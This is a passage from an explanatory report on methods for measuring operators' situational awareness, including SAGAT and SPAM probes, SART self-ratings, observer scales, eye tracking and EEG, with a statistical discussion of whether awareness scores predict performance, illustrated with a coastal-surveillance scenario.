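A negative c means that the operator tends to accept statements, a positive c means that she tends to reject them, and a c of zero means that she favors neither response. The table compares two invented operators who each judge 20 true and 20 false statements.

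| | Careful operator | Credulous operator |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 16 (0.80) | 19 (0.95) |
| False statements accepted | 4 (0.20) | 12 (0.60) |
| Correct answers overall | 80% | 67.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 |
| Bias (c) | 0 | −0.95 |

If all the statements had been true, the credulous operator would have scored 95% and the careful one 80%, and the tester would have ranked them the wrong way round. The credulous operator's answers to the false statements show that she accepts most of what she is told. She is somewhat worse than the careful operator at telling true from false, but the larger difference is that she requires less evidence. She might well agree that every radar station is working, or that the small boat came from the local harbour. Edgar and colleagues caution that people don't necessarily use everything they accept as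 true. A tester therefore can't assume that she is equally credulous about the classifier's alerts.

Edgar and colleagues generally prefer other measures, called A′ and B″, and use the name QUASA for the version based on d′. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and H is at least as large as F, then

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

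A′ is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The careful operator has an A′ of 0.88 and a B″ of 0, and the credulous one has an A′ of 0.81 and a B″ of −0.67. A′ still works when an operator makes no mistakes, whereas d′ becomes infinite, and it also works better with small numbers of answers. However, B″ is undefined for a perfect score, and Edgar and colleagues accept that none of the available measures is ideal.

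They regard 20 statements per scenario as the absolute minimum. With ten true and ten false statements, one extra hit would raise the careful operator's d′ from 1.68 to 2.12.

False statements are also harder to write than true ones, because they must be wrong by enough to matter to the operator but not so wrong that they test nothing. Edgar and colleagues suggest making the error slightly larger than the operator can tolerate. If a pilot has to know the aircraft's height to within 50 metres, a false statement could be wrong by 51 metres. If the coastal operator has to know the landing time to within five minutes and the boat is 35 minutes away, the false statement could put it 41 minutes away.

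After each answer, the operator also rates how sure she is on a four-point scale from guessing to certain. The tester uses these ratings to measure how aware the operator believes she is, which can differ from how aware she actually is.

Edgar and colleagues found this difference in a laboratory task modelled on security work. They asked 42 people to imagine they were watching surveillance pictures for a possible terrorist threat. For each of 104 street scenes, participants judged whether the person shown was a potential threat, rated their confidence, and then learned whether they were right. The researchers defined a threat by a hidden rule, such as whether the person was carrying a bag, and reversed the rule halfway through without telling participants.

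The researchers excluded 17 of the 42 participants who hadn't learned the first rule well enough. Comments from these 17 afterwards suggested they had relied on stereotypes of a threatening person instead of the feedback. Among those who had learned the rule, scores fell sharply after the reversal, but confidence stayed about the same. In a similar task with abstract shapes, confidence had fallen along with the scores, after a slight delay. Edgar and colleagues suggest that the mention of terrorism made participants fall back on what they thought they already knew.

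In both tasks, participants who ended up biased towards rejecting statements mostly failed to work out the new rule, while those who became more accepting tended to recover. The researchers formed these groups after looking at the data, and in the surveillance task the difference in final awareness was not statistically significant, so this pattern is only a lead for further research. The tasks show that QASA can detect a loss of awareness that the researchers deliberately caused, but both tasks repeated a single statement 104 times, whereas a control room involves many facts at once.

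### Can probes detect a real difference?

In 2021, Endsley published a meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM. She counted how often each method detected a difference in SA that researchers had reason to expect, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. Green and colleagues describe an early study of this kind, in which an objective test of SA showed that pilots were better able to find enemy aircraft with new avionics than with the old system.

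SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies. The rate was 94% in the 64 studies that used it as intended, which meant freezing the scenario, analysing the answers by level or by probe, and having enough participants. Calculated from these two percentages, the rate in the other 88 studies was about 80%. Those studies departed from the intended method, for example by asking probes only at the end, using just one or two freezes, or combining all the answers in one score. SPAM detected the expected difference in 64% of studies.

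Comparing SPAM's 64% with SAGAT's 94% would be unfair because the 94% excludes badly run SAGAT studies. Comparing it with SAGAT's 85.5% is fairer but still loose. Studies mostly tested the two methods on different tasks, where researchers expected different effects on awareness. Some of those effects may have been larger than others, and some may not have existed. If researchers expected a new display to improve awareness and it didn't, a correct finding of no difference would still count against the method.

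A sensitive measure should also find no difference where there is none, and these percentages don't measure whether it does. If a study counted as a success whenever any one level or probe showed the expected difference, studies that analysed more of them separately had more chances to succeed. This could explain part of the gap between 94% and 80%. Moens and colleagues add that published studies may have better probes than unpublished ones, or than an agency would write for its own use. The sensitivity figures are still encouraging for a coastguard that wants to compare two displays, provided it prepares its probes carefully. Other researchers have criticised Endsley's statistics on a separate question, whether the scores predict performance.

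There is much less evidence about other probe methods. QUASA detected the expected difference in four of six studies, but six studies are too few to rank it against SAGAT or SPAM.

### Does the test disturb the operator?

Endsley found that freezing the task to ask questions, as SAGAT does, caused harm less often than asking them during the task, as SPAM does. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found that it harmed performance or workload, while 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM did. This is probably because operators have nothing else to attend to during a freeze, but with SPAM they have to answer while the task continues.

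A split this uneven would rarely arise by chance, though 11 studies can't rule out occasional harm. Even if a quarter of all SAGAT studies would find a problem, 11 in a row could still find none. Other research has found problems. Moens and colleagues mention a construction study that found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT, and Edgar and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which interruptions impaired people's performance on a test of spotting driving hazards. Some participants have also complained about the freezes, which matters if an agency needs experienced staff to volunteer for more tests.

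These studies looked at whether probes made people perform worse or work harder, but probes could also change what people know without doing either. In 1995, Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that stopping a simulation to ask questions may disturb the awareness the researcher wants to measure, and that the questions can act as cues. If the coastal operator had to name the sector where a lack of alerts is least informative during a freeze, she would probably watch the radar stations more closely afterwards. Her performance might even improve, and the tester would then overestimate how well she copes on a normal night.

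Moens and colleagues consider this objection only partly answered and call for more research. In the meantime, a tester can run some crews through the same scenario without probes and see whether they behave differently. Edgar and colleagues suggest adding irrelevant, unscored statements so that operators can't easily tell what the test is about.

Another common objection is that SAGAT tests memory, because operators answer with their displays blank. Endsley's meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, so people with better memories don't seem to have an unfair advantage. But that finding doesn't show which facts an operator should keep in her head. A Patriot crew with a minute or less to decide has little time to look anything up. A coastal operator has time to check a contact's exact speed, so a blank-screen probe about it would be a poor test of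 whether she is ready to act. The task analysis should therefore record what information the operator needs and how quickly she needs each piece.

### Would the same operator get the same score again?

A reliable test gives similar results when the same person takes it again in similar conditions. Green and colleagues wrote in 2023 that meta-analyses indicate both SAGAT and SPAM are reliable. Moens and colleagues found much less evidence of this. One of their 14 reviews covered five SAGAT studies, only two of which reported evidence of reliability, which was positive but low-quality. None of the reviews reported evidence of reliability for SPAM or the variants of SAGAT.

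Some studies have measured internal consistency, the extent to which people who do well on one probe also do well on the others. In a study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.7 is a common minimum for a questionnaire. For the 42 statements about the factory fire, it was −0.01, so firefighters who did well on one statement were, on the whole, no more likely to do well on the others.

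A personality questionnaire with a figure of −0.01 would be worthless, because its items are all supposed to measure the same trait. A good set of probes, however, should reveal uneven awareness, such as that of a coastal operator who follows the patrol boat closely but never looks at the radar status panel. Edgar and colleagues leave open whether probes should be correlated. If they aren't, the tester can learn little from a total score and should report which facts the operator knew.

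Internal consistency can't show whether an operator would get the same result next week. This matters less when comparing two displays, because chance variation in individual scores tends to average out over enough operators and scenarios. It matters a great deal if an agency wants to use scores to decide who is fit for the night shift. The agency would first have to test the same operators at least twice, with different scenarios of similar difficulty, and check that those who did badly the first time also did badly the second.

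## What do ratings, behaviour and body signals measure?

A tester can't freeze a live night shift, and SPAM's questions may distract the operator just when she needs to watch a boat. Self-ratings, observer ratings, staged events and body sensors don't interrupt the task. But they don't involve asking her what she knows about the situation at sea, so the tester has to infer it.

### The operator's own rating

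The best-known self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). After the task, the operator rates how much attention the situation demanded (D), how much attention she could supply (S) and how well she understood what was happening (U). In a short version, she rates each from 1 to 7, and the tester calculates

SART = U − (D − S)

The score can range from −5 to 13. The formula is based on the idea that people lose track of a situation when it demands more attention than they can give it. The table shows invented ratings from two operators who both worked through the small-boat scenario.

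| | Followed the boat | Never noticed the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (D) | 6 | 2 |
| Supply (S) | 5 | 4 |
| Understanding (U) | 5 | 6 |
| **SART** | 5 − (6 − 5) = **4** | 6 − (2 − 4) = **8** |

The operator who didn't notice the boat gets the higher score. Her night was quiet only because she overlooked it, and she can't take into account what she never saw. In *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises*, Matthews and Beal (2002) raise the same problem with soldiers, who may not know what information they lack. They add that soldiers' opinions of how well they or their unit performed may influence the ratings.

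The formula is especially awkward for tests of AI because if a classifier takes over the searching and the demand rating falls from 6 to 3, the SART score rises by three points even if the operator knows no more about the sea. In the invented experiment where the classifier seemed to improve perception but worsen comprehension and projection, SART could have shown a clear gain.

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Mica Endsley compared self-ratings with scores from two probe measures, SAGAT and SPAM. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and probe scores, though a few found a moderate one. SART scores correlated with workload ratings, and self-rated awareness correlated with confidence. In one study that used true-or-false statements, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but got fewer of them right.

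Endsley, who invented SAGAT, concludes that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. But a disagreement between two measures doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Many studies are also too small to detect a weak link. A study with 20 participants would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four. Even so, a correlation of 0.3 would be far too weak for a tester to use SART in place of probes, and we would expect self-ratings to be linked with confidence if people can't rate what they haven't noticed.

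The Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS), designed for infantry, measures awareness and workload separately, which avoids one of SART's problems. Soldiers rate how well they could identify what mattered, understand it, predict what would happen and decide what to do, and then how much mental effort each took. Matthews and Beal tried it on eight cadet platoon leaders and eight cadet squad leaders after a mock assault. They expected the platoon leaders to rate their awareness higher because platoon leaders had a broader view of the mission, and the results matched. However, the higher ratings could equally reflect the confidence that comes with a senior role.

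Self-ratings are still cheap, and testers can use the same questions for any system. Most SA measurement in operational tests uses surveys, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. Green and colleagues accept surveys for systems that might affect awareness as a side effect, but advise against relying on them when awareness is a critical part of the system. That warning applies to a classifier that an agency buys to help operators understand what is happening at sea.

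Self-ratings, like the confidence ratings in QASA, are more useful alongside probes. Suppose an operator rates her understanding at 6 out of 7 but gets only 40% of the comprehension probes right. She is in more danger than a colleague with the same probe score who rates herself at 3, because the colleague has a reason to check the radar status or ask for help.

### An expert's rating

An observer can notice things that the operator doesn't know she has missed. In *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*, Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001) developed the Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (SABARS) for infantry officers. They carried out a goal-directed task analysis with infantry experts and used it to write SAGAT probes and a list of 28 behaviours that suggest good awareness. Observers watched experienced and inexperienced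 officers lead a platoon through four simulated missions in a town, and rated each behaviour on a five-point scale.

Observers rated the experienced officers higher on gathering information, following procedures and keeping the big picture in view. The probes also distinguished the two groups, and they showed what each group knew in detail that ratings of habits can't provide. Experienced officers were better at placing friendly and enemy forces on a map and knew more about the enemy's strengths, while less experienced officers knew more about their own side's strengths.

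Endsley's 2020 review cites an infantry study with 14 participants, apparently this one, in which SABARS ratings correlated positively with SAGAT scores. This is the main evidence that SABARS measures what a person knows, and it is weak. If each participant contributes one data point, a measured correlation of 0.6, for example, would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.86. The evidence also comes from the developers, since Strater and Endsley worked at SA Technologies, which lists both SAGAT and SABARS among the measures it pioneered.

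Matthews and Beal tested SABARS in the same field exercise as MARS. The observers found it easy to use and relevant, but it was labour-intensive because an experienced soldier has to follow one leader throughout the mission. Ten officers and sergeants rated the 16 cadets. They gave platoon and squad leaders similar ratings, although the researchers had expected platoon leaders to do better on this measure too. The observers' overall rating of a cadet's awareness strongly predicted ratings of the cadet's performance, but an observer impressed by a leader may rate that leader higher on everything.

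A coastguard couldn't use the infantry list as it stands. It would have to carry out its own task analysis and write new items, such as:

- checks which radar stations are feeding the classifier;
- looks at a track's history before accepting or dismissing an alert;
- tells the supervisor when a boat could land, without waiting to be asked.

The scale is called "anchored" because its ratings are tied to descriptions of behaviour. For the alert item, a 1 might mean that the operator accepts or dismisses alerts without opening the track, and a 5 might mean that she compares the track with at least one other source every time. *Beyond Happy Hour* (Phillips, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) recommends such scales for military assessment because they give observers structured criteria. Without these criteria, observers may rate the same behaviour differently.

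Even with good criteria, observers can't see much of the operator's job. A platoon leader moves about and gives orders, so an observer can infer a good deal of what the leader is thinking. The coastal operator may sit silently for an hour while she follows six boats in her head. An observer might give her low marks for inactivity and high marks to a colleague who opens the radar panel every ten minutes but misreads it. Observers had similar trouble with a rating tool for surgeons' non-technical skills. Their ratings were consistent in some categories but unreliable for situational awareness.

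### Events that require awareness

A tester can learn more about what the operator knows by staging an event that she can handle correctly only if she knows what is going on. In the invented control room, the tester could cut the feed from the northern radar station at 01:40 without sounding an alarm. An operator who notices might phone the station, turn a camera to the north or ask the crew of a fishing boat what they can see. The tester records whether the operator does any of these and how long she takes. The tester asks no questions, so the operator gets no hint that anything is wrong.

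The right action doesn't prove that an operator was aware of the failure, because she may phone the station every night at two. The tester therefore needs matching runs in which nothing fails. Suppose 9 of 12 operators phone the station within five minutes of the failure, but 4 of 12 also phone in the matching runs. The failure then explains only about five of the nine calls. An operator who doesn't phone may still have noticed the failure and decided, reasonably, that the small boat in the south was more urgent. A short interview afterwards can help to separate these cases, though an operator may claim to have noticed something she learned about later.

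To find out which level of awareness has failed, a tester needs events that require different kinds of knowledge. An operator can react to a new contact as soon as she perceives it. To question why a "fishing boat" is leaving harbour in a storm, she has to understand what fishing boats normally do. To warn the patrol crew that two boats will land at the same time, she has to project both tracks. If she handles the new contact well but misses the other two problems, the display probably shows enough data but gives her too little help interpreting it.

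Staged events produce little data. A tester could ask 15 probe questions in a two-minute freeze, but an operator who saw three staged radar failures in one night would start to expect a fourth. Green and colleagues also warn that established behaviour-based measures are scarce, so a test team has to validate its own beforehand or risk that they don't work.

Green and colleagues suggest another source of behavioural data for military tests, though they describe the idea as preliminary and unvalidated. Commanders already tell their units which facts they most need, called essential elements of information. A tester who knows the ground truth can check how many of these facts a unit reports, how many it gets right and how long it takes. A coastal operator asked for 20 facts might report 15 and get 12 right, taking six minutes on average. Her supervisor needs these reports anyway, so the measure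 would not add to her work.

A language-model assistant would undermine this measure. If the assistant drafts the reports and the operator forwards them unread, all 20 facts could still be correct. The score would then measure the joint performance of the operator and the assistant, which is useful to know, but it would no longer measure the operator's awareness.

### When the team has to respond

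Many events are too big for one person to handle. Saner (2009), citing Gorman, Cooke and Winner, notes that complex military operations require coordinated awareness among team members as well as high individual awareness. Gorman, Cooke and colleagues measure this coordinated awareness with a method called Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST). The tester puts an unexpected obstacle in the team's way and scores how the members perceive it and coordinate to get around it.

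Suppose a drifting barge blocks the harbour, so the patrol boat can't leave. The harbour master sees the barge, but the coastal operator can't. A tester could score the following steps:

1. The harbour master notices the barge and realises that it matters to the patrol.
2. The harbour master tells the operator.
3. The operator tells the patrol crew and her supervisor.
4. Together they send a boat from the next harbour in time to meet the smugglers.

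The score shows where information stopped being passed on. If the harbour master told only a clerk that a boat couldn't move, and the clerk told nobody, the operator could know everything on her screen and still order that boat out. At Kenwood High School, news that an alert had been cancelled was similarly lost somewhere between the reviewers and the principal's decision to act.

The same scheme can cover software that recommends or orders patrols. The tester would add one step to check whether somebody told the software about the barge, and another to check whether it then changed its recommendation. If it kept recommending the blocked boat, the tester would check whether the operator noticed and overruled it.

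CAST suits the view that awareness can be spread across people and machines, because it doesn't require everyone to know everything. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about any one operator. A team may get around the barge because the supervisor happened to be on the quay, while the operator remains confused. The obstacle also has to surprise the team, so the tester needs a new one for each run.

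### What eye tracking can show

An eye tracker records where the operator looks, how often and for how long, without interrupting her. It mostly measures perception. If it shows that she looked at the small boat for two seconds at 02:10, she probably saw it, but she may have taken it for a fishing boat.

The data are more informative when she hasn't looked. If she never looked at the radar status panel, and the tester can rule out other sources such as a phone call or a remark from a colleague, she almost certainly doesn't know about the failure.

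*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that compared body signals with a direct measure of SA. Eye tracking was the most common technique. SA scores correlated with eye movements that people largely control, such as how long they look at something, but not with blinking or pupil width. Among ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. Some of these correlations may have arisen by chance, because an eye tracker yields many measures and testing many of them makes a false positive more likely.

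Testers can also easily misread a long look. An operator may keep looking at a contact because it interests her, because the symbol is hard to read or because her mind is elsewhere. In driving studies, distracted drivers looked at the relevant parts of the scene less often but for longer each time.

Workload and emotion affect eye movements too, and changing light makes the recordings less reliable, which matters in a dark control room with bright screens. The tracker needs calibrating for each person and can be uncomfortable with glasses. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, a tracking error of one degree is about a centimetre on the screen, which could be the distance between a smuggler's boat and a trawler on a crowded chart.

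An AI system makes gaze data harder to interpret because the display directs the operator's eyes. If the classifier puts a flashing red symbol on a vessel, she will look at it. A tester may find that she looks at suspicious vessels much more often with the classifier than without it, but this mainly shows that the symbol attracts attention. Probes about those vessels would show whether she learned anything from looking.

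### Why brain signals are ambiguous

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface. Researchers hope to use both methods to detect failures of comprehension and projection, which eye movements don't reveal. Zhang and colleagues found that EEG studies had consistently positive results but were too few to support strong conclusions. Results for heart activity were mixed.

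EEG researchers usually divide the signal into frequency bands. Theta waves have about 4 to 8 cycles a second and alpha waves about 8 to 13. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, describe how different mental states change these bands in overlapping ways:

| State | Theta activity | Alpha activity |
|---|---|---|
| High mental workload | Rises | Falls |
| Mental fatigue | Rises | Rises |
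| Lack of sleep | Rises | Falls |

An operator who has slept badly can therefore produce much the same pattern as one who is very busy. If an operator is both busy and mentally tired, the opposite changes in alpha may cancel out, and monitoring software could miss the problem. Alpha also rises when a person's mind wanders. According to Hamann and Carstengerdes, the effects of mental fatigue on EEG appear after about 45 minutes of a task, which is early in a night shift.

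Adding fNIRS doesn't reliably distinguish workload from fatigue, because activity at the front of the brain increases with both. Even in laboratories, the accuracy of recognising workload by combining the two techniques has ranged from 49% to over 80%. Hamann and Carstengerdes write about workload, not SA, but the same difficulty applies to inferring SA from these signals.

Workload can also be a misleading measure of SA. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that SA fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task with unmanned inspection vehicles. A sensor that measured only workload would have appeared to predict SA in that task. But people also lose awareness when they only monitor a machine and have little to do, and the same sensor might then wrongly indicate that their SA was good.

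### Does EEG track awareness itself?

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried to separate awareness from workload. Participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation in which people without pilot training do several cockpit-like jobs at once. They did these jobs at three levels of difficulty, and in a further condition they only monitored the automation. The researchers recorded EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24, including 18 who had both. Everyone also answered SAGAT probes and rated their workload.

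SA scores during monitoring were only about half as high as during active work, which is strong support for the out-of-the-loop problem. The researchers also calculated an EEG engagement index. Such an index compares the faster beta waves, at about 13 to 30 cycles a second, with slower activity. One common version is

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

The index predicted SA scores even after the researchers accounted for workload, task difficulty, performance and differences between participants. fNIRS didn't correlate with SA. The title of an earlier driving study by some of the same researchers links both techniques to SA (Festa, Bracken and colleagues, 2024, *EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction during a driving task*), so the value of fNIRS may depend on the task.

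Festa and colleagues also report 76% accuracy in using EEG to distinguish active work from monitoring, not in estimating how much someone knew. A system could do well at this task by detecting whether a person was busy with the controls. The link between the engagement index and SA is more relevant, but it describes a pattern within the study's data. The headline results don't include a test on people whose recordings were left out when the model was built.

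### Estimating a score from six sensors

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), a team at the University of Colorado and the Draper laboratory, went further and tried to predict the SA scores themselves. They recruited 31 people aged 20 to 38 for *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica. They first released the paper as a preprint, then published it in a journal in April 2026.

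Each participant wore sensors for EEG, fNIRS, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance during a 24-minute version of the NASA simulation. Participants watched dials, took over when an autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies and pumped fuel between tanks. The researchers stopped the task 12 times, every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, six for each level of SA. For example, they asked whether a pump was on (perception), whether a tank's level was rising (comprehension), or whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds (projection).

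The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions and averaged them over three consecutive stops. They then fitted models to 80% of the data and predicted the scores in the remaining 20%, repeating this until they had predicted every score. They measured success by

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A Q² of 1 means the model predicts every score perfectly. A Q² of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score every time, and a negative Q² means it does worse.

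| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model choosing from all six sensors' data | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| A separate model for each sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

As a check, Smith and colleagues shuffled the SA scores 50 times so that they no longer matched the recordings. Models built on the shuffled scores did worse than the six-sensor models every time, so the recordings do contain information related to SA. But a Q² of 0.41 means the typical error (the root mean square) is only 23% smaller than the error from always guessing the average score. The Q² of 0.48 for two sensors is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose those sensors after seeing how well each had done on the same data.

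### Would it work on a new operator?

These scores leave that question open. Smith and colleagues split the data set into five equal parts and put some of each participant's data in every part, so the models always made predictions for people whose other trials they had been trained on. A model could have learned to recognise a person by, for example, their usual pupil width, and then predicted that person's usual score. If differences between people accounted for half of the variation in scores, a model that did only this would reach a Q² of about 0.5. Shuffling scores between people also breaks the link between a person and their usual score, so the comparison with shuffled data doesn't rule out this explanation.

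The averaging creates another overlap because neighbouring scores share two of their three stops. A score the model had to predict could therefore be made up largely of answers it had already used. The researchers discarded models that fitted the training data too closely, using a check that left out whole participants, but the published Q² values don't come from that check. A fairer test for an agency would leave out all of one person's data, predict that person's scores and repeat this for everyone.

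The averaging also means each score covers about six minutes of work. The coastal operator has ten minutes to decide about the patrol boat, so a warning based on a similar average could arrive after more than half of that time has passed.

A further analysis suggests that the results for separate levels are unstable. Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, used what appears to be the same data set of 31 people, but classified SA as high or low instead of predicting a score. Their models beat simple guessing strategies at every level except projection, where they didn't significantly outperform always giving the same answer. Smith and colleagues, however, had found projection the easiest of the three levels to predict. Both analyses found EEG and eye tracking the most useful sensors.

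Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening during real work. They point out that most participants were not trained operators, that yes-or-no questions give noisy scores, and that EEG electrodes take time to fit and pick up interference when people move. A coastal operator who turns to the radio, walks to the chart table and drinks coffee would be harder to measure than a volunteer sitting still for 24 minutes.

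An agency should be especially careful about software that acts on such estimates, for example by handing tasks back to an operator who seems to have lost track of the situation. Suppose a sensor system correctly recognised good awareness 76% of the time and poor awareness 76% of the time, and awareness was poor for 10% of the shift. By the precision formula, only about one in four warnings of poor awareness would be right. The rest would be false alarms about operators, on top of those from the security system itself.

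For now, a tester who can't pause the work will probably learn most from staged events. Adding eye tracking would show whether the operator looked at the relevant information, and a short self-rating would measure her confidence. The table compares the measures in this section with the two main probe methods.

| Measure | What it captures | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Knowledge at all three levels | Task analysis and a simulator | Requires the task to stop |
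| SPAM | Knowledge, and how quickly the operator can find an answer | Task analysis and questions during work | Can add to workload |
| SART | How well she feels she understood, and how stretched she felt | A few minutes after the task | Follows confidence and workload |
| SABARS | Visible habits that suggest awareness | Task analysis and an expert observer | Misses what she thinks but doesn't show |
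| Staged events | Whether she notices and acts on a particular change | Scripting and matching runs without the change | Few data, and actions can have other causes |
| CAST | How a team shares and uses news of an obstacle | Scripting and records of who told whom | Little evidence about any one operator |
| Eye tracking | What she looked at, mostly level 1 | Equipment and calibration for each person | Looking isn't understanding |
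| EEG | Brain activity related to engagement | Fitting electrodes and expert analysis | Fatigue and workload change the same signals |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface | Fitting sensors and expert analysis | Inconsistent link with SA |

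## Do awareness scores predict performance?

An agency buys a classifier to catch smugglers, so it has little reason to measure its operators' situational awareness (SA) unless SA helps them do that. Researchers test the link by scoring people's SA and performance on the same task and calculating the correlation, r, between the two scores. An r of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The average correlation is positive, but researchers disagree about how large it is and whether it is large enough to justify the theory.

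### How Endsley counted

Mica Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis found that SAGAT is more sensitive than SPAM but that the two predict performance about equally well, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite the meta-analysis as evidence that objective SA scores predicted performance in 89% of studies.

Endsley argued that not every aspect of SA is relevant to every measure of performance. Knowing where the patrol boat is should help a coastal operator send it in time, but it shouldn't help her notice a new contact sooner. Endsley therefore checked whether any SA score in a study predicted any performance score.

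Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, explain the scoring. A paper got 1 point if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation, meaning one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. It got half a point if chance would produce its best result between 5% and 10% of the time, and zero if none of its correlations met either threshold. When Endsley averaged the correlations, she included only those that met one of the two thresholds.

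### What the filter does to the average

Small samples often produce large correlations by luck, so a correlation from a small study must be larger to be significant. With 24 participants, the median in these papers, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to enter Endsley's average. The threshold is 0.44 with 10 participants and 0.13 with 100. The average of the correlations that reach the threshold will therefore be high for small studies, whatever the true correlation is.

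Suppose that two papers each tested 24 operators and correlated their scores at each level of SA with their performance. The correlations are invented.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Comprehension | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Projection | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| **Mean of all three** | **0.22** | **0.35** |
| **Mean of those above 0.27** | **0.45** | **0.48** |

The six correlations average 0.28. If we drop the three that are too small and average what is left in each paper, the result is 0.46. Both papers (100%) would also count as showing that SA predicts performance, even though half of the correlations were too small.

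Bakdash and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. They collected all 241 correlations reported in detail in 38 of Endsley's 46 papers. Only 117 were significant. The mean of all 241 was 0.29, so the filtered mean of 0.46 was more than 50% higher.

The 89% success rate is also less impressive than it sounds. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study with 24 participants has a 41% chance of getting a significant result from a single test. The papers typically reported three correlations each, and the chance that at least one of three is significant is

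1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 79%

With four correlations the chance is 88%, so a modest link is enough to produce a success rate like Endsley's. The formula overstates the chance somewhat because it treats the correlations as independent, when a paper's correlations usually come from the same participants. Even if SA had nothing to do with performance, the rule would give a full score to 14% of papers with three independent tests.

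The figure of 0.29 may be too high. In fourteen of the papers, researchers tested another 139 correlations but gave no figures for them, generally because the results weren't significant. In ten papers, researchers analysed repeated measurements of the same people as if each came from a different person. Bakdash and colleagues also point out that they used Endsley's list of papers and did not do a new literature search.

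Endsley used the same "at least one" rule to judge the sensitivity of SAGAT and SPAM, so those success rates could also be inflated, although Bakdash and colleagues didn't recalculate them.

### Larger reviews and Endsley's reply

Bakdash and several of the same colleagues then did a full search for a meta-analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (2022), which covers 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of SA. The mean correlation was 0.26. The plausible range for an individual effect ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so SA scores may predict performance well in some settings and not at all in others. The mean was similar, at 0.24, in a 2020 preprint of the analysis that covered 492 effects from 38 papers.

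Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, combined 265 effects from 87 studies dated 2000 to 2024. The effects cover seven factors that may influence SA, and the link between SA and performance. Yuan and colleagues describe that link as moderate and positive. Researchers usually call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate. Bakdash and colleagues describe the link they found as weak on average, but the two teams may be using different words for similar correlations.

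In a 2025 article, Endsley and Sasangohar dispute the lower figure, objecting that Bakdash and colleagues ignored how particular aspects of SA logically link to particular aspects of performance. This is a fair objection to a simple average. If 40% of the pairings in the literature were relevant and had a true correlation of 0.5, and the other 60% had one of 0.1, the mean would be 0.26, which would badly underestimate the correlation for the relevant pairings.

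But the reply doesn't justify the 0.46, because Endsley's method used the results to determine which pairings were relevant. An irrelevant pairing that correlated by chance would pass that filter as easily as a relevant one. A fairer method would have experts mark the relevant pairings before seeing any correlations, then average the correlations for all of them, including the weak ones.

Some evidence also counts against relevance as the main explanation. Most papers reported several pairings, so if relevance mattered most, we would expect the correlations to differ a lot within each paper. In the 38 papers, the estimated true correlations varied about half as much within papers (a standard deviation of 0.11) as between them (0.21). This isn't conclusive, because some teams may have matched all their measures well and others badly.

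### How much is 0.26?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. At a correlation of 0.26, SA scores account for about 7% of the variance in performance. At Endsley's correlation of 0.46, they would account for 21%.

If situational awareness (SA) and performance scores both follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58% of the operators in the top half for SA will also be in the top half for performance. The figure would be 65% with a correlation of 0.46 and 50% with no correlation. An agency that selected operators by SA score alone would therefore do only slightly better than chance if the correlation is 0.26, and moderately better if Endsley is right and it is 0.46.

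### Why a real effect can look small

A correlation of this size doesn't mean that awareness is unimportant. Imagine that half of the operators understand what the small boat is doing and half don't. Those who understand make the right decision 90% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. A right decision leads to an interception in 80% of cases, because patrol boats break down and smugglers turn back. A wrong one still leads to an interception in 20% of cases, because another patrol happens to be nearby. The interception rates are then:

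- **with good SA:** 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%
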